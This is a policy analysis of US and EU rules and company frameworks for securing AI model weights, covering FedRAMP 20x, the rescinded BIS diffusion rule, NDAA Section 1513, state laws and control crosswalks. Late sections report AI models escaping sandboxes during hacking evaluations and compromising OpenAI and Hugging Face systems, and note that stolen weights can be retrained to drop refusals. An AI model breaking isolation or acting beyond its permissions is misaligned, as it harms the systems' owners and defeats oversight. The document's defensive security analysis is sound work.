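For model weights, an hourly check would be much better evidence than a written description, provided someone builds the check. Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change* notes that the 2026 rules largely expect providers to define and justify their own security methods. One company might measure outgoing traffic from its inference servers, while another checks only that its firewall is on. FedRAMP's old High baseline includes SC-7(10), so an assessor has to ask about exfiltration tests. An assessor who works from outcomes instead may need to know enough about model theft to raise the subject.

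FedRAMP staff reviewed only 13 of the 26 complete submissions during the first 20x pilot, partly because of a government shutdown, according to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*. The easiest route is Class A, for which FedRAMP (2026) accepts a SOC 2 Type II report, a common private audit of how a company's controls worked over a period. Once the service has a federal customer, the provider has 12 months to begin moving to a higher class.

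Perplexity, an AI search company, earned the first full Class C certification under FedRAMP 20x in the fall of 2026. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reported that Google's Gemini for Government held a Class B pilot certification and that Anthropic had begun the process. No service had reached Class D, so AI services at the old High level still depend on Rev5. FedRAMP planned to pilot Class D in late 2026 and offer it formally in early 2027. It will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications on June 11, 2027, and existing ones will last until at least the end of 2028. The rules for Class D will largely determine whether the High baseline's specific exfiltration requirement survives the move to 20x.

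### Effects on the developer's other copies

Government work could still improve a developer's security beyond its government service. FedRAMP counts policies, procedures and employees among the resources it assesses, and companies rarely want two sets of them. A developer that introduces stricter staff screening or faster incident response for its government service may well apply it across the company. Engineers who have written automated checks for FedRAMP 20x could run them on the training cluster for little extra money, and repeated independent assessments make it harder to let these practices lapse. RAND's SL4 also includes FedRAMP High, so a developer aiming for that level would need to do much of this work regardless.

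The separate government version of ChatGPT illustrates the opposing case. A company can build a small environment that meets the requirements and leave everything else unchanged, which is usually the cheapest way to pass. Where AWS or Microsoft runs the service, the developer may have even less to change, because the assessment covers mostly the cloud company's staff and equipment. Each new environment also holds another copy of the weights.

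A rough calculation shows how large the benefit would have to be. Suppose thieves have a 5% chance per year of stealing the weights from the training cluster, and a new government copy carries its own 1% chance. If the two risks are independent, the total rises to nearly 6%:

1 − (0.95 × 0.99) ≈ 0.0595

To bring the total back to 5%, the developer would have to cut the risk at the training cluster to about 4%:

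1 − (0.95 ÷ 0.99) ≈ 0.040

Even a perfectly protected government copy would not reduce the original 5%. These figures are invented, but whatever the real figures are, an extra copy adds risk unless the work of deploying it improves security elsewhere.

That improvement is more plausible when a developer sells to agencies directly, because its own employees and procedures have to pass the assessment. It is much less plausible when the developer gives its weights to a cloud company that already has the approvals. Such a company holds the IL6 copy of OpenAI's models, so although that copy has the strictest protection of the unclassified and Secret deployments, it probably does the least for the security of the weights OpenAI keeps itself.

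## US laws and rules on the security of model weights

FedRAMP and the Defense Department's Impact Levels protect the copy of a model that processes government data. Protecting the developer's other copies takes a law, rule or contract that binds the developer itself. Four US measures deal directly with the security of weights, but none of them currently makes a private developer apply a named list of controls:

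| Measure | Whom it binds | Weights it covers | Standard it sets | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal AI diffusion rule (2025) | Exporters and approved data centre companies | Closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations | FedRAMP High, nine further SP 800-53 controls, and limits on output | Never enforced; formally rescinded in November 2026 |
| Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act | Defense contractors | AI that the Defense Department acquires | A framework that draws on NIST's SP 800 series | Enacted; contractors' duties depend on the framework |
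| California's SB 53 (2025) | Large frontier developers | "Unreleased" weights | The developer's own published framework | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (2026) | Large frontier developers | The developer's model weights | Safeguards against theft, tampering and unauthorized access | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

The US government has abandoned the diffusion rule, but the rule went further than any other in applying SP 800-53 to weights that private companies own. Its text is therefore the best guide to how a legally required list of security controls might work.

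### The export rule of January 2025

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricts exports of technology with military uses. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended those restrictions to model weights. A company would have needed a licence to send unpublished weights to any other country if training the model had taken at least 10²⁶ operations.

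By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each training token, the 2-terabyte model would have reached that threshold after about 17 trillion tokens:

10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹³ tokens

BIS used training computation as a rough measure of capability. It also exempted closed models that were less capable than the best open model, because no one would need to steal a model when a better one was openly available. Each stronger open model would therefore have exempted more closed models from the rule.

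BIS planned to presume denial of licence applications for most of the world and approval for 18 partner countries. Companies headquartered in the United States or a partner country would not need a licence, even for a data centre in most other countries, if the recipient met security conditions. The rule also covered weights that foreign developers had trained on chips subject to US export law.

An export rule gives model weights only limited protection. A laboratory that trained and ran its model in the United States could have ignored the security conditions, even though its weights could have been stolen there too. US export law can treat showing technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, but BIS exempted employees of American and partner-country companies. BIS also left developers free to sell access to their models over the internet.

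### Conditions for data centres

BIS wrote the security conditions for "validated end users", companies it would approve to receive large numbers of AI accelerators without a separate licence for each shipment. Anyone using the licence exception for weights had to make sure the recipient met three paragraphs of these conditions, which covered baseline security, AI-specific security and staff.

For the baseline, BIS required data centres to comply with SP 800-53 in line with FedRAMP High and to add nine controls and enhancements:

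| Addition | What it would do for a weight store |
|---|---|
| AC-3(7), role-based access | Ties permission to read weights to a person's job |
| AT-2(1), practical exercises | Tests staff with simulated attacks |
| CA-8(3), facility penetration testing | Has testers try to get into the building |
| CM-7(4), unauthorized software | Blocks listed programs |
| CM-11(2), software installation | Lets only privileged users install software |
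| IR-4(14), security operations centre | Gives a dedicated team the job of detecting and handling attacks |
| PE-3(3), continuous guards | Puts guards at entrances day and night |
| PM-3, security resources | Requires the company to budget for security |
| PS-7, external personnel | Applies staff security rules to contractors |

Two of the nine add almost nothing to NIST's High baseline. The baseline already includes PS-7. It also includes CM-7(5), which allows only approved programs to run and is much stricter than a list of forbidden programs.

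The other seven would help, particularly against someone who walks into the building. But neither FedRAMP High nor BIS's additions include dual authorization (AC-3(2)) or hardware-enforced separation (SC-49), so a data centre could have met every baseline condition and still let one administrator export the weights. FedRAMP High did include SC-7(10), which calls for exfiltration tests.

BIS also required companies to rate weights high for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The high availability rating was a mistake, because it calls for an alternate storage site with extra copies of the weights, and a company could hardly use tailoring to drop that site once the regulation had fixed the rating.

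The conditions don't mention CNSSI 1253, although BIS borrowed elsewhere from the rules for classified work. To judge foreign ownership, it used factors from the manual for companies that hold classified contracts. It also applied three sections of the Defense Department's building criteria for rooms that hold sensitive intelligence, and banned windows in the areas where servers run.

An outside assessor had to attest to compliance with the baseline every year. The assessor had to be a FedRAMP-recognized firm that had already assessed a cloud service at the High level.

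### A limit measured in months

The AI-specific conditions were better suited to weights. Companies had to follow NSA guidance and keep weights on dedicated devices that no other organization used. They also had to review every interface through which someone could reach the weights, even indirectly, and limit each one's output rate to what its legitimate purpose required.

If the cap was high enough for someone to extract the weights in six months or less, the interface could offer only narrow functions, such as answering prompts. For the 2-terabyte model, the dividing line is about 127 kilobytes per second:

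2 × 10¹² bytes ÷ 1.58 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 127,000 bytes per second

At 200 bytes per second for each answer, that threshold is equivalent to about 630 answers at a time. Almost any public service would exceed it and have to restrict what its interface could do. An internal tool that gave researchers open-ended access to a server with the weights could stay below the threshold or close to it.

This condition resembles the SL5 draft's bandwidth cap, but it is easier to comply with because the limit depends on what the service needs. It is also weaker. If a popular service needed 5 megabytes per second, an intruder who took over its interface could copy the whole model in under five days without exceeding the limit. BIS did not require hardware to enforce the cap, and it applied the six-month test to each interface separately, so ten interfaces just below the threshold could together leak the model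 in about 18 days.

BIS also told companies to secure these interfaces against attempts to use a model's answers to imitate it. NIST's baselines omit the closest control, AC-23.

BIS required the company to vet staff before they could enter a data centre without an escort. The company had to exclude people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an arms-embargoed country, such as China. It also had to run an insider threat programme. These measures would have reduced the chance of employing a malicious administrator, but would not have prevented one from acting alone.

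Other conditions protected the accelerators themselves. Companies needed a plan for secure shipping, with a documented chain of custody, inspection on arrival and a report to BIS within 30 days of any theft or tampering. These requirements are more specific than the supply chain controls in NIST's High baseline.

### Two years on the books

Companies had until January 15, 2026, to meet the conditions on baseline security, AI-specific security and staff, but they never had to, because in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and told officials not to enforce it. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), BIS said the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies and damaged diplomatic relations.

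A year after the announcement, the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect because Commerce had not finished the procedure for removing it. BIS then removed it through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

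A control list for private model weights was binding law for ten months, but nobody enforced it. The November rule focuses on chips and on companies that use them remotely, and BIS's summary of the rule's changes lists no new restriction on weights.

### Section 1513 and defense contractors

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) orders the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI that the department acquires. The framework must cover theft, tampering, insider threats and supply chain risks, among others. Congress enacted the section on December 18, 2025, as part of its annual defense policy law.

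The definition of the protected technology explicitly includes model weights, along with "all associated components involved in the development and deployment lifecycle" of an acquired system, such as source code, training data and the methods used to build the model. This scope is potentially much broader than that of a FedRAMP assessment. A company that supplied the 2-terabyte model might have to protect its training cluster as well as the servers that process the department's prompts.

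A contractor could object that the department has bought access to a service, not the AI system behind it. Congress also told the department to tailor requirements narrowly to what each contractor does, which could lead it to regulate only hosting. The requirements would then not protect the developer's original weights, so the department should specify in the contract rules whether those weights are covered.

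Congress told the department to draw on existing documents, "including the NIST Special Publication 800 series", as far as feasible, but did not choose a control list. The 800 series includes SP 800-53 and many guides that contain no controls. The framework should also extend an existing program such as Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), through which the department checks that contractors protect sensitive information.

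CMMC would be a weak starting point for valuable weights. Its second level covers the 110 requirements of SP 800-171, which RAND places at SL3. The third and highest level adds 24 requirements from SP 800-172, a supplement for defending against skilled attackers. SP 800-172 calls for dual authorization of sensitive operations, but the department left that requirement out of the 24. A framework that extended CMMC would therefore start without a dual authorization requirement, as NIST's High baseline does.

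For the most capable AI, Congress set a higher bar. The strictest requirements must give protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems". Those systems follow CNSSI 1253, so the sentence points to its baselines without naming them. The distance from CMMC is large:

110 + 24 = 134 requirements, against about 530 controls and enhancements

The comparison is rough, since one requirement can cover several controls, but it suggests that the department would have to write a new top tier. How strict that tier is will depend on how "similar" is interpreted. Even a complete copy of CNSSI 1253 would not require a second person to approve an export.

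The department must also weigh better security against slower AI development. Contractors can use this requirement to argue against almost any strict control, including those that researchers would notice most.

Contractors have no duties under section 1513 until the department writes the framework into its purchasing rules. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) accordingly refers to compliance with the framework "once developed". Congress required a status update within 180 days (by June 16, 2026) but set no deadline for the framework itself.

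### California and Illinois

State laws apply even to developers that have no federal contracts and export nothing. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, places its main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

Each of these companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the cybersecurity practices that protect the company's unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. It must also describe how the company incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

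The law doesn't say which standards those are. A company could plausibly cite any of these:

| Document | What it contains | Would two people have to approve an export of weights? |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's Cybersecurity Framework | Broad outcomes, such as protecting stored data | No |
| SP 800-171 | 110 requirements in the version that CMMC uses | No |
| SP 800-53, High baseline | 370 controls and enhancements | No |
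| SP 800-218A | Practices for AI developers | Only as an example of extra protection |

The first company could write two pages about encryption and access reviews. The third company would need an inventory of every copy, separate audit logs, tests of its defences and hundreds of other safeguards. Both would have described how they incorporate a national standard. A company could probably also say that it uses part of a standard, since its duty is to describe its approach.

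Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a company breaks its own framework. A promise in the framework that two people will approve every export is therefore enforceable. This also gives the company's lawyers a reason to promise less, since a general statement such as "We restrict access to authorized personnel" is legally much safer than a commitment to shred every failed drive.

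Outsiders may not learn much from the published version either, because companies can redact details to protect their cybersecurity. Some secrecy is sensible, since a thief could use details such as an exfiltration limit. But a company can reveal that it meets a named baseline without revealing its settings, and customers could then compare it with other companies.

The word "unreleased" leaves another gap, because it might refer to weights that a company has not published or only to models that are not yet on the market. On the second reading, this provision would stop covering the 2-terabyte model the day the company began selling access to it, even though the weights would still be secret.

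California's incident reporting rule is also narrow, because it counts theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it quietly, the developer would not have to report the theft under this provision.

The Illinois law requires large frontier developers to adopt cybersecurity safeguards against theft, tampering and unauthorized access, according to Nee in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*. This is more direct than California's law, which requires a company to describe its safeguards and then do what it said. A developer can't satisfy the Illinois law by candidly describing poor safeguards.

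A regulator or court would still have to decide how good the safeguards must be. Nee recommends layered cybersecurity, governance and monitoring beyond what companies use for ordinary software, but almost any large developer could say that it already has these. A list of harms also leaves open the hard question of whether the safeguards should be able to stop a foreign state or only a criminal gang.

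### Federal action in 2026

The main federal initiatives of 2026 are voluntary and focus on what models can do. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, created a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the testing framework was complete.

The order could affect weight security through its provisions on early access. The government asks developers for up to 30 days with a covered model before they release it to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes that there are no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner. This matters little if a partner only sends prompts to the developer's servers, but if it receives a copy of the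 model to run itself, nobody outside the process can tell what security it was required to have. The Federation proposes that NIST publish criteria in consultation with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. A minimum security baseline for storing weights would be an obvious criterion to include.

On September 29, 2026, the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with Trump. They committed to internal controls, oversight teams, independent external auditors and a committee to review the auditors' findings, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). California passed laws the same month to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors. These evaluators and auditors could examine how well a company protects its model weights, but they would need a standard to measure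 it against.

### Naming controls or setting results

The main argument for naming a control list in law is that the theft of model weights may go unnoticed. A regulator therefore can't check whether a company has prevented theft in the way it can check a pollution limit by measuring emissions. With a control list, an assessor can find missing safeguards before a theft occurs.

A list also stops companies from choosing the easiest standard and lets regulators use existing assessors and procedures. BIS could require yearly attestations because FedRAMP had spent years accrediting firms to do them.

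The diffusion rule is also good evidence for the opposing view. In January 2025, BIS tied the rule's conditions to FedRAMP High, a grade that FedRAMP replaced with Class D sixteen months later. If the rule had survived, BIS would have had to rewrite its central requirement within months of the compliance date.

Officials can also pick the wrong controls. BIS added a weak software rule to a baseline that already had a strong one, required a high availability rating, and left out dual authorization. A company that spotted these mistakes would still have had to spend its money on the official controls first. Commerce's complaint about burdens deserves some weight, since a long list of controls is expensive for a developer whether or not it addresses the most likely ways of stealing a model.

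Results-based rules avoid these problems. A company can use confidential computing or split keys as soon as they work, without waiting for a regulator. But a requirement for "safeguards against theft" is too vague to test. It is more useful if the law specifies which class of attacker the safeguards must defend against, such as RAND's OC3 or OC4.

BIS's six-month test shows that a required result can also be precise. It limits how fast weights may leave through a general-purpose interface, without specifying which product a company must buy. The limit depends on the model's size, falling to about 1.3 kilobytes per second for a 20-gigabyte model. An assessor could check it by timing the transfer of a dummy file.

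The best arrangement is probably a law that specifies the kind of attacker to defend against and a few measurable results, with the list of controls in a separate document that an agency can revise. Section 1513 comes close to this for contractors, because Congress set the level of protection for the most capable systems and left the list to the department. Its weakness is that it sets no deadline for the list, and agencies can take years to write one. NIST's overlay for AI developers would be the natural control list for a wider law, but it has not been written yet.

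Without waiting for anyone's list of controls, a law could require a second person to approve every export of weights and require the developer to test each year whether a file of the same size can be taken out of its network. Neither requirement depends on a particular technology or on a grade that an agency might rename, and an assessor could check both within days. They would not stop a state that can corrupt two employees, but they would do more than any US measure so far to prevent a single administrator from taking the model.

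## Company security frameworks and the EU Code of Practice

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each described some form of control that stops one person from reaching model weights alone. No federal baseline requires such a control for exports. The companies described these controls under voluntary frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities their models might gain and the protection they plan for models that gain them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind use RAND's security levels to describe that protection, while OpenAI relies on ISO 27001 and SOC 2, two common standards for commercial security audits. None of the three ties its commitments to SP 800-53.

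### Capabilities, attackers and promises

The protection depends on what a model can do in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*:

| Company | Capability | Security for the weights | Attacker to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Helps people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 protections | Individuals and small teams |
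| Anthropic | Replaces the rare experts needed for new weapons of these kinds | At least ASL-3; roughly SL4 recommended for the industry | Well-funded teams |
| Anthropic | Automates or dramatically speeds up AI research | Security research and full logging; roughly SL4 recommended for the industry | Top states and insiders |
| Google DeepMind | Adds severe harm through weapons, hacking or manipulation | Security Level 2+ | Insiders and well-funded groups other than states |
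| Google DeepMind | Has substantially accelerated AI progress | Security Level 3 | As in RAND's SL3 |
| Google DeepMind | Can do the work of any Google team that improves AI | Security Level 4 | As in RAND's SL4 |
| OpenAI | "High" in biology and chemistry, hacking or self-improvement | Security controls | None named |
| OpenAI | "Critical" | Safeguards during development too | None named |

Anthropic separates its own commitments from its recommendations for everyone. For the first capability, it commits to maintaining its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which it first applied in May 2025. It describes in some detail the filters that block dangerous answers, but summarizes the security side as "a number of noteworthy security controls". Its 2025 announcement was more specific and listed two-person authorization for access to weights. At that time, ASL-3 was not meant to protect against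 the most sophisticated insiders or against states that specifically target the company.

SL4 appears only among the recommendations, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers paused to add security while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of AI development. For a model that automates AI research, Anthropic promises to complete "moonshot" security research projects and to log all critical development work, with AI searching the logs for suspicious behaviour. This would be far more thorough than ordinary audit record review (AU-6), but it could not stop a theft.

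The recommended level of security also depends on politics. Anthropic recommends that developers prepare for the strongest plausible attacker not bound by a credible safety regime, and says that members of such a regime need not treat one another as threats to their weights. An international agreement could therefore lower the recommended level even if spies remained just as capable. That seems risky, since a state can sign an agreement and keep spying.

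Google DeepMind discloses more about its measures. Its Level 2+ starts from RAND's SL2 and may add background checks, a dedicated insider risk team, sandboxes for untrusted inputs, and red teams that imitate advanced attackers. Level 3 may add measures to prevent "unilateral access" and data exfiltration, and Level 4 may add isolation of the weights and stronger data centre security.

Google DeepMind adopts RAND's goals but not its lists of measures. RAND's list for Security Level 4 includes FedRAMP High, the main link to SP 800-53, but a Google system at that level does not have to meet it. The levels are also only recommendations. Google DeepMind can accept a lower level if its security matches what others apply to similar models, or if it decides the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

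### Models that are good at hacking

The three companies differ most over models with strong hacking skills. Anthropic's table of thresholds has no row for them. Google DeepMind accepts that states might want such a model but recommends only Level 2+. It argues that defenders could use automation to adapt after a theft, and that stricter security would slow innovation.

OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. A Critical model can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI responded with stronger encryption of the weights, isolated testing and restricted network access, and paused work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches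 Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) also lists checkpoint encryption, which protects the snapshots that a cluster saves during training.

By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two routes to severe harm that its safeguards must cover: malicious users and unauthorized actions by the model itself. It does not treat theft of the weights as a separate route, although a thief could get around most of the safeguards against malicious users. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone with a copy of the weights could use servers that OpenAI does not monitor to retrain the model until it refused nothing.

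This makes Google DeepMind's argument less persuasive for a model like Astra. Defenders may well adapt eventually, but OpenAI reports that Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. A thief could exploit such flaws from the first day, before defenders had found and patched them.

OpenAI has since reduced the ways out of its training systems. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access. This is stricter than the High baseline, which permits any connection the organization has approved.

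### Naming an attacker or naming safeguards

RAND defines each security level by the kind of attacker a system should stop, whatever safeguards it uses. At SL3, that attacker is a crime syndicate. Federal baselines specify the safeguards instead, so a system meets the High baseline if all 370 controls and enhancements are in place and working, regardless of who attacks it.

Each approach can miss weaknesses that the other would catch. A company can implement all 370 controls and still have its weights stolen by a single administrator. It can also claim in good faith to meet SL3 and be wrong, because an assessor cannot observe how its defenses would perform in an attack that has not happened.

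The usual substitute is a red team, which plays the attacker. Suppose a red team makes ten independent attempts to steal a dummy weights file and fails every time. Its chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 26%, since a team that good would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time:

(1 − 0.26)¹⁰ ≈ 0.05

The company would need 59 failures in a row to rule out even a 5% chance with the same confidence. A hired team also probably lacks the skills and budget of a foreign intelligence service. By contrast, an assessor can check in an afternoon whether the system requires a second person's approval for an export.

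A company that has specified which attackers it expects has a reason to choose some controls over others. A developer worried only about criminals might accept a software firewall around the weights, while one that expects attacks from a state should pay for hardware separation (SC-49).

### Translating a RAND measure into controls

RAND's table of security measures for weights includes one numbered MW.SSI-2: RAND tells organizations to "isolate weight storage to prevent external access and interaction." It links the measure to model theft and other threats on lists from OWASP and BIML, two organizations that study software and machine learning security, but not to SP 800-53. The nearest controls are probably these:

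| Part of the measure | Nearest control | What an assessor can check | In NIST's High baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the storage | SC-7(21), isolation of components | A boundary around the components that the developer names | Yes |
| Isolate the storage | SC-32, system partitioning | Separate domains for different parts of the system | No |
| Isolate the storage | SC-49, hardware-enforced separation | A hardware mechanism between the domains | No |
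| Prevent external access | SC-7(5), deny by default | A list of allowed connections, with everything else blocked | Yes |
| Prevent interaction | AC-4, information flow enforcement | Rules for what data may pass between systems | Yes |
| Stop theft, the underlying aim | SC-7(10), prevent exfiltration | Records of tests | No |

RAND's measure is explicitly about weights, but the corresponding NIST control, SC-7(21), does not mention them. It has blanks for the components to isolate and the business function they support, so a developer could meet the text by isolating its payroll servers and leaving the weights where they are. A developer that implemented only the High baseline would also cover only half of the table.

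Translating the controls back into a short phrase loses detail. If a developer has all six controls but tells its customers only that it isolates weight storage, they cannot tell whether hardware or software separates the store from the office network, whether anyone has tried to get a file out, or what counts as external. The phrase also does not mention the necessary connection to the inference servers, which an intruder would try to use. SC-7(5) would require the developer to allow that connection explicitly, and an assessor could ask about it.

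### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes the kind of attacker that companies should defend against and lists security measures. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models. Unlike the US federal rules, the act covers models based on their capabilities and their presence on the European market, whether or not a government uses them.

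Under the Code's safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, each signatory sets a "Security Goal" that names the attackers its safeguards should stop. The goal must cover insiders and non-state outside attackers, plus any others the company expects given what its models can do. Each company decides for itself whether to expect attacks from states, and must include them if it does.

The chapter's measures include:

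- a register of every device and location that stores weights
- encryption of weights in storage and in transit
- confidential computing, where appropriate
- review of the interfaces that can reach the weights, and limits on their output
- background checks and other protection against insiders
- independent security reviews

A signatory to the Code can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. The Code's register resembles CM-12 in the High baseline, except that NIST lets each organization decide which information to track, while the Code specifies model weights. Confidential computing goes beyond what the High baseline requires.

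OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is the company's public summary of how it follows the Code, and it doubles as the framework that California's SB 53 requires. The controls in the last column are an illustrative match:

| Heading | What OpenAI says it does | Nearest SP 800-53 controls |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model weights | Encryption, continuous monitoring, multi-factor login, multi-party approval, logging, physical access controls | SC-28(1), SC-8(1), SI-4, IA-2(1), AC-3(2), AU-2, PE-3 |
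| Interfaces to unreleased weights | Authorized staff only, regular access reviews, rate limits | AC-3, AC-6(7), SC-7(10) |
| Insider threats | Screening, training, monitoring for unusual activity, sandboxes with restricted outgoing traffic | PS-3, AT-2, AC-2(12), SC-39, SC-7(5) |
| Assurance | Red teams, penetration tests, vulnerability scans, outside audits | CA-8, RA-5, CA-2 |

Two of these measures correspond to enhancements that the High baseline lacks. Multi-party approval matches AC-3(2), and rate limits would help with SC-7(10). But OpenAI gives multi-party approval only as an example of its access controls, and it does not list the actions that need approval, state the rate limits or name a class of attacker. Under SP 800-53, the company would have to specify those actions as a parameter. The word "unreleased" is as ambiguous here as in SB 53.

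### ISO 27001 and SOC 2

OpenAI supports its claims with an ISO 27001 certificate and SOC 2 Type II audits. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company assesses its own risks, selects controls to address them and justifies its choices, and an outside body then certifies the management system. OpenAI also follows three related standards for cloud services (ISO 27017), personal data in public clouds (ISO 27018) and privacy management (ISO 27701). In a SOC 2 Type II audit, an independent accountant tests the controls the company has described.

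Both provide evidence from outside the company, but the company has much more say over the controls than a federal agency does under a baseline. An auditor might confirm that staff reviewed access to the weights every quarter, as company policy required, without deciding whether quarterly reviews are frequent enough for model weights. As with FedRAMP, the assessment may also leave out the training cluster.

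OpenAI also mentions the NIST AI Risk Management Framework as an influence. This voluntary guide is separate from the similarly named Risk Management Framework that federal agencies follow, and a company can use it without implementing SP 800-53.

### A crosswalk from commercial controls to SP 800-53

A crosswalk matches the requirements of one framework to those of another, so that a company can reuse its evidence. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, publishes a set of 243 requirements called the AI Controls Matrix. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* rates how well SP 800-53 covers each one:

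| Coverage by SP 800-53 | Requirements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full (85–100%) | 37 | 15% |
| Substantial (65–84%) | 161 | 66% |
| Partial (40–64%) | 43 | 18% |
| Weak (1–39%) | 2 | 1% |

The average is 74.4%. Open Security Architecture considers physical access and encryption key generation comprehensively covered. A company with a federal authorization could probably reuse much of its evidence on both.

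Some gaps disappear once a company fills in NIST's blanks. For data encryption, Open Security Architecture lists SC-8, SC-13 and SC-28, but counts a gap because the matrix extends encryption to model parameters and training data. But SC-28 has a blank for the information to protect, where a developer can write "model weights". Other gaps are more substantial. In the crosswalk's entry on input validation, Open Security Architecture notes that NIST has no controls specific to AI interfaces, such as limits on how often a model can be queried. The closest is AC-23, data mining protection.

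The mapping contains errors, so the percentages are less precise than they look. The entry for sandboxing AI covers red teams, and the entry for protecting AI caches covers where models come from. The second mistake matters for weights because a cached copy on an inference server is easy to overlook. Open Security Architecture also swaps CP-3 and CP-4, NIST's controls on contingency training and contingency testing.

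Open Security Architecture calculates the 74.4% score by starting from each requirement in the matrix and looking for matching NIST controls, so a NIST control with no counterpart in the matrix would not lower the score. A company that satisfies the whole matrix therefore cannot conclude that it satisfies 74.4% of SP 800-53. The explanations also tend to name whole controls, such as SC-7, whereas dual authorization and exfiltration tests are control enhancements, so a company that relied on the crosswalk could easily miss both.

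### Who checks the companies

Anthropic sets out the most detailed terms for outside review. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report on its models' dangers and its safeguards, including security. An outside organization, which cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, would review a nearly complete version. It would then publish comments, within 30 days if possible, on the report's reasoning and on whether the redactions in the public version were justified.

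These terms apply automatically only if a report has significant redactions and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, can request a review at other times. About once a year, Anthropic also pays a third party to check whether it followed the policy's procedures, but not whether the results were good. Reading about a safeguard in a report does not test it, so even a favourable review would be weaker evidence that the weights are secure than a failed attempt to steal them.

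Google DeepMind says Google's security infrastructure undergoes penetration testing and other assessments, but does not promise to publish the results or use outside testers. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the new Level 2+ but criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgment and for its limited external accountability.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an incident in which the company's models, during an internal hacking evaluation, broke through the controls meant to isolate them. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the evaluation, so the incident is poor evidence about its public service, though it is better evidence about the sandboxes that OpenAI lists among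 its protections for weights.

### Flexible frameworks and a common list

The companies argue that nobody can write a good list of safeguards far enough ahead. Anthropic wants risk governance to be "proportional, iterative, and exportable", and says AI is developing too fast for it to specify the necessary safeguards in detail. Google DeepMind also expects the measures at each level to change substantially. Events in 2026 partly support this argument. OpenAI announced stricter rules for Astra the day after it decided it could not rule out the Critical level, while NIST has worked on its AI overlays for more than a year without finishing one.

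The episode also supports the critics. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, had already noted that OpenAI had not specified its responses to Critical capabilities. The company therefore set the requirements only once it had a valuable model waiting for release, when it had the strongest reason to keep them manageable. Eleven days after the first announcement, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework itself.

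A company can also withdraw a promise that becomes inconvenient. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic now argues that some of its earlier commitments make sense only if other companies match them. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi accepts that a company's own plans can differ from its proposals for the industry, but thinks Anthropic should at least try very hard to do what it wants everyone to do.

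Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree widely about what counts as good protection, and thinks third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate. OpenAI wants governments to require developers and the companies that host models to secure their systems, and supports independent assessments. Both companies therefore accept outside requirements in principle. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether developers should have to argue that their security is adequate or implement a list of controls.

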